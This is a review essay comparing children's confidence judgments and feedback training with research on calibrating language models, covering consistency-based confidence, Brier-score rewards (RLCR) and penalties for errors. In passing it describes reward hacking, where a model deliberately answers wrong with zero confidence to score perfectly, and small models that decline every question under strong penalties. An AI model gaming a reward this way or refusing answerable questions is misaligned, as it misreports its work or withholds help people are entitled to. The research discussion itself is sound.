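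Koriat tested this with data from 41 adults who answered 105 general-knowledge questions twice. They repeated 95% of the answers they had been more confident in and 74% of the rest.

Consistency is a good guide to truth only when most of the considerations point to the right answer. For example, someone asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may have heard a lot about Sydney and almost nothing about Canberra. Nearly everything that comes to mind will favour Sydney, so she will choose it quickly and confidently, and choose it again next week. Someone who picks Canberra based on mixed hunches will be right but less sure.

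Koriat separated the questions that most people got right from those that most people got wrong. The gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.47 for the first group and −0.24 for the second, so people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones on the second group. The same reversal occurred within individuals who compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes five times. On the comparisons they usually got wrong, they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

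This also offers an explanation for overconfidence. People's answers are generally more consistent than accurate, so confidence that follows consistency will tend to be too high. For example, someone who always names Sydney as Australia's capital is consistent but wrong every time.

The self-consistency model has good support in adults, but applying it to children is an extrapolation. The children in Koriat and Ackerman's study saw each question only once, so we can't tell whether their confidence would have predicted giving the same answer again. They used speed to judge their answers, which fits the model but fits equally well with a simple belief that quick answers are right.

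### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used ten small models with publicly downloadable weights and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option and treated this as its accuracy. They then trained a copy of the model, together with a probe that reads its internal activity, to predict that number before answering. This training resembles the metacognitive feedback that some children receive, because it moved each prediction towards the model's actual chance of being right.

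Before training, the researchers asked the models for their chance of being right as a percentage, and the answers had a correlation of 0.04 with actual accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held back from training, and it rose for every model and every set of questions. The first figure comes from the models' stated percentages and the second from a probe that reads their internal activity, so some of the improvement may come from the change in method. An untrained probe can't serve as a baseline because it gives arbitrary numbers.

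A high correlation could arise in two ways. The model might have learned which questions it gets right, or it might have learned to report how firmly it favours one option. Yax and colleagues separated these by measuring output consistency:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's answer, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is the sum of each option's probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. Consistency is 0 if a model gives each of four options a 25% chance, and 1 if it gives one option 100%.

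Now suppose the model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. Its consistency is about 0.88 in both cases, just as always answering "Sydney" is consistent whether or not Sydney is correct.

On the medical questions, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, made predictions of its accuracy that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. Plotted against actual accuracy, the predictions form a U, because they were high on questions it reliably got right, lower on questions where its answers varied, and high again on many questions it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

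Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to how close the test questions were to the training questions. In arithmetic, they trained the models on addition, subtraction and harder multiplication, then tested them on multiplication by a single digit. In medicine, they held back whole subjects, such as ophthalmology, from training.

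Two further results support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency on science or medicine questions, so the difference doesn't come from arithmetic training itself. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more closely the predictions followed consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

On science and medicine, the models first learned to make predictions that followed consistency, on both training and test questions. Later they learned their accuracy on the particular training questions, but this didn't carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare predicting from consistency to a first-person view, in which the model draws on its own state, and predicting from learned accuracy to the view of an outsider who has watched the model answer similar questions before.

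Consistency is still useful on unfamiliar topics, where its correlation with accuracy is high (0.81). But it is least useful for the errors that matter most to someone relying on the model, which are the ones the model makes firmly and repeatedly.

### Is the judgment really about oneself?

A student who says "I'll probably get this one wrong" may know something about her own weaknesses, or she may just see that the question is hard for anyone. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these possibilities in 20 models that had no special training in predicting their accuracy. They asked each model whether it could answer questions from six collections covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and then checked whether it could. Their main test compared models in pairs to see whether a model that said it could answer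 a question did better on it than one that said it couldn't.

It hardly ever did so more often than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average was 0.04 for general-knowledge questions and 0.07 for one collection of mathematics problems. The small effect on factual questions disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar overall accuracy. The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's estimate of difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own.

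In the mathematics collection, the effect remained between models of similar accuracy, but mostly when one had been trained to reason step by step and the other hadn't. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. This is a sensible way to find out, but it doesn't show that a model can predict whether it can solve a problem without first trying it.

Moran and Whiting also found that the average judgment of all the models usually predicted a model's successes better than that model's own judgment did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for its own judgment. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of pairs, because averaging cancels out random errors and would help even if each model had some private knowledge of itself. The yes-or-no format may also have hidden finer differences. Moran and Whiting cite an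 earlier experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than outside observers, so training may create self-knowledge that these models lacked.

Yax and colleagues' models had such training and learned to follow a particular model's consistency. But other models may be inconsistent on the same questions. Testing whether the trained predictions are about the model itself would require checking whether a predictor trained on one model forecasts another model's accuracy equally well.

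Researchers don't appear to have tested children in this way. The nearest human parallel is *Confidence judgments* (Koriat, 2019), a study of 120 adults. It used a deliberately unusual mix of 108 questions, half of which most people got right and half of which most people got wrong. People's confidence barely correlated with whether they were right (gamma = 0.05), but correlated more with whether they had given the majority's answer (gamma = 0.25). On ordinary general-knowledge questions, where people are right about three quarters of the time, the majority's answer is usually correct, and confidence predicts both accuracy and agreement with the majority.

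Baer and colleagues' experiments with four- to seven-year-olds tested whether children who judge themselves well also judge others well, which is a different question. Existing data might be enough for a direct test. Koriat and Ackerman's 20 children in each grade all answered the same 40 questions, so one could check whether a child's confidence predicts her own right answers better than it predicts her classmates'. If it doesn't, much of what looks like children's self-knowledge may be a sense of which questions are hard.

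### How far the likeness goes

The evidence best supports a likeness between trained models and adults. In both, confidence rises with consistency, even when the consistent answer is wrong. Consistency means slightly different things in the two cases. In Koriat's theory it is agreement among the considerations a person calls to mind, whereas Yax and colleagues measured how strongly a model favours one option. The comparison extends to children mainly because they judge their answers by how quickly they reach them, and speed may be a sign of consistency.

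In Yax and colleagues' experiment, a model answers every question in a single pass through its network, whether the question is easy or hard, so there is no equivalent of speed. But a model that reasons in writing can leave traces of hesitation. Moran and Whiting built a simple statistical program that measured the length of the reasoning each model wrote while judging whether it could answer, and counted words such as "maybe," "wait" and "stuck." On three of the six collections, the program predicted the model's success better than the model's own verdict did. These models' reasoning contained signs of doubt that their verdicts did not reflect, just as the young witnesses' exploration of a lineup indicated accuracy when their confidence ratings did not.

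Children and trained models also differ in how they use a clue. A child uses speed to judge an answer she has just given, and can then withhold it. Yax and colleagues' training left the adapted copy of the model unable to answer questions, so it serves as a separate tool for predicting the original's performance. Its predictions could help a developer decide which answers to check, but they don't change how the original model behaves.

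A learner that judges its answers only by their consistency has no internal sign that a firmly held belief is false, so the correction has to come from outside. The arithmetic results suggest that this can work, since the models learned to predict low accuracy even for answers they gave consistently. But the benefit was limited to questions close to the ones they had trained on. None of the child studies tests whether correction spreads further in people, for example whether a child who learns that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia becomes less sure that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey.

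## Does learning which answers were right teach a learner to know when it is right?

Learning which answers were right does little by itself to teach a learner to know when it is right. Young children who hear "right" or "wrong" after each answer mostly stay overconfident, and a language model rewarded only for right answers can end up equally sure of everything it says. Models become much better at judging their own answers when the reward also depends on how well their stated confidence matches whether they were right. Children who get similar feedback on their confidence may improve a little, but the experimental results are mixed.

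### The two kinds of feedback

Much of the research comparing performance feedback with metacognitive feedback comes from Claudia Roebers and her colleagues at the University of Bern. In Kolloff and colleagues' training game, children learned what zoo animals eat, chose each animal's food from four pictures, and picked a smiley face to show how sure they were. In the performance feedback group, children who chose the wrong food heard, "You have chosen the wrong food. Don't worry. It wasn't easy." In the metacognitive feedback group, children who had been very sure of the wrong food also heard that it was "a pity that you are very certain," while those who had been very unsure heard, "Very good that you are very uncertain."

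A child who gets metacognitive feedback learns whether her confidence rating fitted her result. She could work this out for herself, because she has just given the rating and performance feedback shows whether her answer was right. Performance feedback would be enough if she kept her rating in mind, compared it with the result and remembered the comparison next time. The experiments therefore test whether children make this comparison unaided, and whether it helps when someone else makes it.

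### Two training experiments

Buehler, Ghetti and Roebers (2025), in *Repeated Feedback Can Benefit Seven-Year-old’s Uncertainty Monitoring in a Memory Task*, studied 127 Swiss first graders with an average age of about seven and a half. They randomly assigned four classrooms to metacognitive feedback, three to performance feedback, and four to a control group that played attention games. In each of six sessions, children in the feedback groups watched two cartoon characters answer four questions about animals and their food, then answered eight themselves and got feedback on each.

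Before and after the training, every child took a test that Kolloff and colleagues also used, with Japanese characters and a seven-step thermometer for rating confidence. The test gave no feedback, and its pictures and confidence scale differed from those in the training, so a child couldn't do well on it just by having learned which smiley face earned praise.

Kolloff and colleagues ran a longer version with 214 kindergartners, who were about a year younger on average. They assigned children individually and gave them twelve sessions, two or three a week. The table shows discrimination in both experiments, in steps on the thermometer. A value of 0.61 means that children rated their right answers 0.61 steps higher than their wrong ones.

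| | Seven-year-olds, before | Seven-year-olds, after | Six-year-olds, before | Six-year-olds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive feedback | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Performance feedback | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Control | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Among the seven-year-olds, discrimination rose only under metacognitive feedback. After adjusting for differences in age, grammar and reaction time, Buehler and colleagues estimated that it rose 0.59 steps more than in either the control group (p = 0.026) or the performance-feedback group. If the seven steps run evenly from 0 to 100%, the gap between these children's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones grew from about 10 percentage points to about 16. Neither kind of feedback improved their memory for the characters.

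This result is fragile. The effect did not appear in an analysis of variance that the researchers had preregistered, or committed to before analysing the data. They prefer the statistical model that did find the effect because it is more sensitive and can allow for children sharing a classroom. But the control group's discrimination fell by 0.22 steps for no obvious reason, and this fall accounts for more than a third of the estimated benefit. The metacognitive feedback group also started with the lowest average, so some of its rise may be chance variation evening out.

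The children's ratings during the six sessions are another reason for caution. *7- and 8-Year-Olds’ Struggle With Monitoring Inaccuracy Persists Despite Feedback* (Kolloff, Roebers and Buehler, 2023) analysed these ratings for 112 children from the same project and found that neither kind of feedback improved discrimination during the training. If the training taught children to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, we would expect some improvement in the game they practised on. However, each session had only eight questions and children had only four faces to choose from when rating their answers, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

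Kolloff and colleagues found that training had no effect on the six-year-olds' bias or discrimination. Bias fell from 0.34 to 0.28 across the whole sample, but it fell in the control group too. The drop came almost entirely from better memory, since the children got 35% right on the first test and 40% on the second, while their confidence stayed about the same.

The two experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, discrimination rose under metacognitive feedback and fell under performance feedback. The difference between those changes was 0.59 steps for the seven-year-olds and 0.44 for the six-year-olds. Among the six-year-olds, however, the control group also improved slightly, and differences of this size between the three groups could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20).

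The six-year-olds' ratings during training show a similar pattern. Their discrimination rose slightly with metacognitive feedback and fell slightly with performance feedback. The two groups diverged by 0.02 points per session on the four-point smiley scale (p = 0.03), or about a fifth of a point over the course. Metacognitive feedback probably has a small advantage over performance feedback, but the evidence that it is better than no feedback comes only from the older children.

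Training did not change how much the children relied on speed as a clue to whether an answer was right. Both feedback groups did get faster, going from about 6 seconds per question to about 5, while the control group only got down to about 5.6. Before training, the children took slightly longer on wrong answers than on right ones, but afterwards the feedback groups answered just as quickly when they were wrong. Kolloff and colleagues suspect that the children had learned to get through the task efficiently rather than to think about how sure they were.

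Only the children given metacognitive feedback began to answer quickly when they were very unsure as well as when they were very sure, a pattern researchers usually see in older people. These children might have been recognizing sooner when they had no idea, though Kolloff and colleagues call this highly speculative.

### What earlier experiments measured

An earlier experiment from the same group was more encouraging. In *Using feedback to improve monitoring judgment accuracy in kindergarten children*, van Loon and Roebers (2020) tested 105 five- and six-year-olds on picture-matching puzzles. After each match, the child said whether it was right or wrong, then received performance feedback, metacognitive feedback or none. Both kinds of feedback helped children notice their errors, and metacognitive feedback helped more, but about 70% of errors still went unnoticed, according to Kolloff and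 colleagues' summary.

A child who becomes more willing to call any answer wrong will catch more of her mistakes, but she will also reject more of her right answers. Noticing more errors therefore doesn't necessarily mean she has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The children also judged how many reward points they deserved for the whole task, and performance feedback helped more with this judgment than metacognitive feedback did.

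In other experiments, performance feedback did not correct children's overconfidence. Kolloff and colleagues describe one by Lipko and colleagues, in which four- and five-year-olds stayed overconfident despite repeated feedback over several rounds of a memory task. In another, O'Leary and Sloutsky asked five-year-olds for confidence ratings over 30 trials. Feedback helped the children monitor the task itself, but they still overestimated their own performance. Most couldn't tell whether they had done better on the easier task or the harder one.

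Buehler and colleagues describe three studies with more encouraging results, in which children aged six to ten rated each answer before and after hearing whether it was right. The second ratings were more accurate. This shows that children believe what they hear and can use the scale to report it, but not that they would be any better at judging an answer that nobody had marked yet.

In *Anchoring Effect of Performance Feedback on Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring*, Kamila Urban and Marek Urban examined how feedback on one answer affects the next. They gave twelve puzzles to children aged about five and a half. Forty children worked on number patterns, and another 59 worked on patterns of objects. After each puzzle, the children rated how sure they were that they had solved it. One group was then told whether they had solved it, and all the children predicted how they would do on the next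 puzzle.

Feedback made the children's predictions more realistic. On the number patterns, children without feedback solved 31% of the puzzles and rated their chances at 3.69 out of 5 on average. Children with feedback solved 35% and rated their chances at 2.98. If the five-point scale runs evenly from 0 to 100%, bias (predicted minus actual success) was about 0.36 without feedback and 0.15 with it. On the object patterns, the two groups' ratings were nearly the same (3.23 and 3.09), and most of the difference in bias came from the feedback group solving more puzzles, 47% against 34%.

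A child who heard that one answer was wrong became less sure of her next answer, even after she had worked on the new puzzle. But feedback did not make children reliably better at noticing a mistake they had just made. Urban and Urban conclude that children use feedback as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little, and rely on it more than on their own experience of the task. The evidence is clearer for the object patterns than for the number patterns, where the estimated effects of feedback on the current rating and on the next one were similar (0.66 and 0.88) and both imprecise.

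Anchoring could explain why performance feedback sometimes reduces overconfidence without improving discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On a hard test, a child often hears that she was wrong, and letting that feedback influence her confidence in later answers brings it down towards her real success rate. But she can't tell much from the result of the last puzzle about whether her current answer is right. Something similar may happen in adults. Buehler and colleagues cite an experiment by Haddara and Rahnev on adults' perceptual decisions. The paper's title reports a "reduction in bias but no change in sensitivity," where sensitivity means discrimination.

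### Why the child studies disagree

Older children seem to benefit more from performance feedback. Buehler and colleagues note that in one study eight-year-olds became less overconfident as they repeated a task, while younger children did not, and that other studies found benefits at nine and ten. School may prepare children to use feedback, since first graders have more experience than kindergartners of being tested and corrected. But age can't explain everything, because the children in van Loon and Roebers's experiment benefited more than those in Kolloff and colleagues' experiment, even though they were younger on average.

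Kolloff and colleagues suggest that the feedback they gave overloaded children's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A child has to remember her answer and her rating while she listens to feedback on both. They cite van Loon and Roebers, who found that only children with high working memory got the full benefit of metacognitive feedback.

That finding may not apply to the children in Kolloff and colleagues' study, though, because they judged each answer immediately after giving it. In BOLD's *Feedback helps kindergartners monitor their performance*, van Loon explained that working memory mattered less for such judgments. It mattered mainly when children decided how many points the whole task deserved.

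Researchers can reduce the load by keeping the feedback on the screen while the child rates her answer. Buehler and colleagues describe an experiment in which this helped five- and six-year-olds. But a child who can still see the feedback doesn't need to judge her answer, so it helps her give the rating without necessarily teaching her to monitor her own knowledge. Children also seem to find feedback on each answer easier to use than a total at the end.

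The experiments also differ in how they delivered feedback. In Van Loon and Roebers's experiment, the experimenter spoke to each child in person, whereas the two later experiments used recorded messages over headphones. An experimenter who is present can check that a child has understood. No experiment has varied age, visibility and delivery together, so it is hard to say how much each matters.

### A reward that also scores confidence

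A binary reward carries the same information as performance feedback, which is whether the answer was right. A child can compare that feedback with how sure she felt, but an algorithm using a binary reward never makes that comparison.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the comparison to the reward. In their method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses what might be wrong with its answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

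reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for evaluating weather forecasts. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
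| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The model does best by reporting 70%. In general, if its chance of being right is *p* and it reports *q*, its expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

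The error has to be squared, or the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence. If the penalty were the distance between *q* and *a*, a model with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.28 on average by reporting 70% and 0.40 by claiming certainty.

The reward for being right is also essential. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods scored only the stated confidence, so a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer removes this incentive under the Brier score, but not under every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic penalty used in pre-training, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

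### What the two rewards do to a model

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with publicly available weights, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers often removed one or both so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. They compared the original model with versions trained with a binary reward and with RLCR on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other tests of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

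| | Original model | Binary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA: expected calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other tests: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tests: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Other tests: expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the binary reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model gave more right answers, not because it got better at judging them. It got 37% of the questions wrong, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. A model that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get exactly these scores. Similarly, a child's bias falls when she studies harder, even if she gets no better at judging her answers.

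On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed, so this improvement disappeared. The calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again matching the share of wrong answers.

Some of this harm may depend on how the researchers asked for confidence. Training on the binary reward had not included confidence statements, so they ended the model's answer with an added sentence prompting it for a number. When they asked the same model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on the other tests was 0.39, about the same as the original model's. Still, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites several other studies in which models trained on binary rewards were systematically overconfident.

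RLCR improved both discrimination and calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. Practice at thinking about uncertainty explains only part of the gain. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 without the written analysis, compared with 0.34 for a model that wrote the analysis but received only a binary reward. The reward therefore mattered much more than the opportunity to reflect. Comparing children who rate their answers with and without metacognitive feedback might show whether feedback matters more than reflection for them too.

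Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar but weaker result. On mathematics, AUROC was 0.47 with the binary reward and 0.67 with RLCR. A separate model trained to predict which of the binary-reward model's answers were right reached 0.78. It learned only from verdicts of right or wrong, so those verdicts contain enough information to teach discrimination if a model is trained to predict them. But the separate model's AUROC fell to 0.55 on other subjects, where RLCR's was 0.60.

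Even with RLCR, models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that in computer programming, RLCR models also tend to state only a few confidence values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. It proposes reading a confidence value directly from the model, instead of having the model write a number, so that the algorithm can correct the value itself. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written number and the Brier score but also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

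### Feedback on consistency

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use the term "metacognitive feedback" for something different. They want a model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer. The model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence to each sentence. The researchers estimate from the repeated answers how consistent each sentence is, and count a confidence as faithful if it is close to that figure. They then ask the model what share of its ratings were faithful and calculate:

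*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

When an answer's ratings are more faithful than average for that question, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + *Z*, which doubles that part if the model predicted the share exactly.

Faithfulness, scored from 0 to 1, rose greatly in ten tests. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 originally, 0.51 after reinforcement learning without the multiplier, and 0.83 after the same reinforcement learning with it. A Llama model scored 0.60, 0.77 and 0.84, respectively.

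It is less clear that accurate self-prediction produced these gains. A model that predicted 50% when 80% of the ratings were faithful would still get a multiplier of 1.91, close to the maximum of 2. Much of the multiplier's effect may therefore have been to put more weight on faithfulness in general.

Despite its name, this method resembles the feedback children received less than RLCR does. The multiplier depends on agreement among the model's own answers, so a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital would count as faithful if it claimed to be certain. Liu and colleagues do include correctness and ordinary calibration elsewhere in the reward. They also report a Brier score that compares the model's consistency with whether its answers are correct, where lower is better. Adding the multiplier improved this score for Qwen3-8B, from 0.26 to 0.19, but worsened it for the Llama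 model, from 0.20 to 0.26.

### How close is the comparison?

RLCR is the closest training counterpart to metacognitive feedback, since it compares confidence with the outcome and improves discrimination. Its benefit is also much clearer than that of metacognitive feedback in children. One likely reason is the amount of training. Each child in Buehler and colleagues' study received feedback on 48 answers, and each child in Kolloff and colleagues' study on about 140. Damani and colleagues' model answered each of 20,000 questions 32 times, which gave 640,000 scored answers.

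A child who hasn't improved after 140 messages might improve after many thousands. But twelve sessions did not help more than six, although the children who had twelve were younger. The tests are also very short. A kindergartner who gets 6 of 16 questions right has a discrimination score based on six ratings of right answers and ten of wrong ones, so a small improvement is easy to miss.

Both kinds of experiment tested whether the training carried over to something new. The children moved from animals and smiley faces to Japanese characters and a thermometer, but they were still remembering pairs of pictures. The model moved from questions about supplied paragraphs to mathematics and science. Its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 on HotpotQA, but they were less accurate as probabilities, with calibration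 error rising from 0.03 to 0.21. Transfer was weaker after training on mathematics, where AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60 on other subjects.

In both cases a computer program checks the answers against a key. Damani and colleagues' program required an exact match on HotpotQA, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording, and the model would then learn to doubt such answers. For mathematics, they found that mistakes in checking could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

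Developers can also have a model answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier attempts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses the share of attempts that were right to help set the confidence the model should state. A child usually answers a question once, so her feedback can only be that she was right or wrong.

This makes the wording of children's feedback a problem. A child who has narrowed the answer down to two foods has an even chance of being right, so she is correct to be unsure. If she guesses right, Kolloff and colleagues' program tells her it is a pity that she was uncertain. RLCR would also give her a higher reward for that guess if she had claimed to be sure, but over many guesses its penalty for confident mistakes would more than cancel the gain. The spoken messages lack this balance, so a child who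 is right 70% of the time hears "very good" most often if she always says she is very certain.

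## Do costly errors teach a learner to hold back?

Penalizing errors makes learners withhold more answers, but it doesn't reliably teach them which ones to withhold. From about age seven, children give more accurate reports when they are allowed to withhold answers. Even when they lose points for mistakes, however, they keep too many wrong answers, apparently because they are too sure of them. Penalties also make language models answer "I don't know" more often, but some small models have responded to strong incentives by declining every question, including ones they could reliably answer.

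### What children gain by leaving things out

Some of this research began with concern about child witnesses. *The Credibility of Children's Testimony* (Koriat, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes how much a witness reports from how much of her report is true. If a witness remembers the answers to 10 of 15 questions and guesses wrong on the other five, a third of what she reports is false. If she says "I don't remember" to those five instead, she still gives the same 10 right answers, and everything she reports is true.

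Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether children's reports are less accurate than adults'. When Poole and White asked children aged four to eight about an event they had seen two years before, 20% of what the children reported was false, compared with 7% for adults. In another study, even kindergartners made almost no errors when they described a short video in their own words.

Koriat and colleagues suspected that some of this disagreement came from differences in how free the children were to leave things out. Koriat and Goldsmith had already tested the idea on adults, whom they paid for accuracy. Some participants had to answer every question, and others could skip some. Within each group, some recalled the answers and others chose from a list. Eyewitness researchers had long believed that recall produces more accurate reports than multiple choice. In these experiments, recall's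 advantage came entirely from the freedom to skip questions.

Koriat and colleagues then ran three experiments with children aged 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. Both groups made their reports more accurate by screening out wrong answers, and the older children's reports were more accurate. Ackerman and Koriat (2011) list this as one of several ways older children and adults are better witnesses than young children.

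Children of this age therefore have some doubt they can act on, yet in several studies they were especially reluctant to say "I don't know." They may not realize that an adult will accept that answer. Mulder and Vrij tested this by telling children that "I don't know" was acceptable, and the children gave fewer wrong answers. Because the instruction didn't indicate which answers were wrong, any improvement in picking them out had to come from doubts the children already had. The warm-up in Meyer and colleagues' experiment, in which three-year-olds learned that it was fine not to know, may have worked the same way.

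Permission to say "I don't know" can also make a child say it more often to every question. A fall in wrong answers is good evidence of monitoring only if right answers fall by a smaller proportion.

### Charging children for mistakes

Roebers and her colleagues have added a penalty for mistakes. In *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children’s Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, Bayard, van Loon and colleagues (2021) tested 305 Swiss children in two age groups, with average ages of 7.6 and 9.6. The children learned the meanings of Japanese characters, took a test and rated how sure they were of each answer. Then they decided which answers to keep. Each right answer they kept earned one point, each wrong one lost three, and withdrawn answers scored zero.

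*Development of Children's monitoring and control when learning from texts* used the same payoffs for questions about reading passages. The researchers described the task as a competition between school classes, but every class received a gift whatever its score. A child who made a mistake therefore lost only points and perhaps some pride.

If a child's answer has a chance *p* of being right, keeping it earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 points on average. This is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. A child who is 70% sure should therefore withdraw her answer even though she correctly believes it is probably right, and a seven-year-old may find that strange.

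Whether a child is too cautious or too bold depends on these payoffs. Koriat and Ackerman's second graders withheld too many answers when the penalty for a mistake was only one point. With a three-point penalty, the same choices would have been nearly ideal. The answers they withheld, 59% of which were right, would have lost an average of 0.64 points each, and the answers they submitted, 77% of which were right, would have gained an average of 0.08. Children may have a general sense of how sure they should be before answering, and fail to adjust it enough when the penalty changes. An experiment that gave the same children both penalties could test this.

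Bayard and colleagues found that children still chose poorly which answers to keep, seemingly because they were too optimistic about their answers. When most of the same children repeated the task a year later with new characters, their confidence ratings and their decisions about which answers to withdraw had improved. To test whether practice was responsible, the researchers compared them with 144 children in the same age range who had never done the task.

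The comparison suggested that the children's confidence ratings had improved mainly because they were a year older, while their decisions had improved because they knew the task. In Nelson and Narens's terms, experience with the game seems to have improved control without doing much for monitoring. Every child played with a penalty, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning about the penalty and how much from familiarity with the tablet, the characters and the rules.

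### Revealing doubt and creating it

A penalty can reveal a learner's existing doubt by giving her a reason to act on it. Teaching her to doubt is much harder, because she has to get better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. Either change can raise her score, but her score can also rise just because she answers fewer questions.

Suppose three children would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered everything. The first answers everything. The second can't tell which of her answers are wrong, but she fears the penalty and withholds half of them at random. The third also withholds half but can partly tell which of her answers are wrong.

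| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right | Score with a three-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | −60 |
| Withholds at random | 30 | 20 | 60% | −30 |
| Withholds selectively | 40 | 10 | 80% | +10 |

A child who withholds half her answers at random will, on average, halve her losses without monitoring what she knows. To tell whether a penalty has brought out real doubt, researchers have to check what share of the kept answers are right. Hembacher and Ghetti's three-year-olds would fail this test, because they hid their doubtful answers without improving their scores.

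Even a rise in that share doesn't show that the penalty taught the child to monitor. The child could have had the same doubts all along and ignored them when mistakes weren't penalized. A better test would be to train some children with penalties and others without, then ask both groups to rate their confidence on a new task with no penalty. If penalties teach monitoring, the confidence ratings of the children trained with them should better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. None of the experiments described here included this test.

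Research suggests that incentives can get adults to use slightly more of their ability to judge what they know. In *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025), participants predicted which words from a list they would remember, and some could earn up to five cents for each accurate prediction. In two experiments with 128 and 129 people, the money made predictions slightly better at distinguishing the words people later recalled from those they forgot, but had no effect on memory. Adults may already take most of their doubt into account when they make such judgments. Children, who are often reluctant to say "I don't know," might have more to gain.

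### Does overconfidence keep children trying?

Training young children out of overconfidence may be a mistake. The developmental psychologist David Bjorklund has argued that overconfidence is useful at an age when children are bad at most things. A four-year-old who knew how poorly she threw a ball or remembered a list might give up, but one who thinks she does these things well keeps practising and improves. On this view, young children's poor monitoring is partly an advantage, and heavy penalties for mistakes could discourage the practice they need.

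Overconfidence may also end practice early, because a child who wrongly thinks she has learned a word stops studying it. Bayard and colleagues cite work by Destan and Roebers in which overconfident individuals made worse decisions about when to stop studying than less confident ones. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on the activity. Throwing a ball is fun even when done badly, and the child can see the result, whereas nothing shows her that she has remembered a word wrongly.

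Bjorklund's argument is also stronger for predictions than for answers. To keep trying, a child needs to believe that she can succeed next time, but not that the answer she has just given is right. She could admit to a guess and still expect to do better tomorrow, so it should be possible to make her more realistic about her answers without discouraging her about future attempts.

### Why grading encourages models to guess

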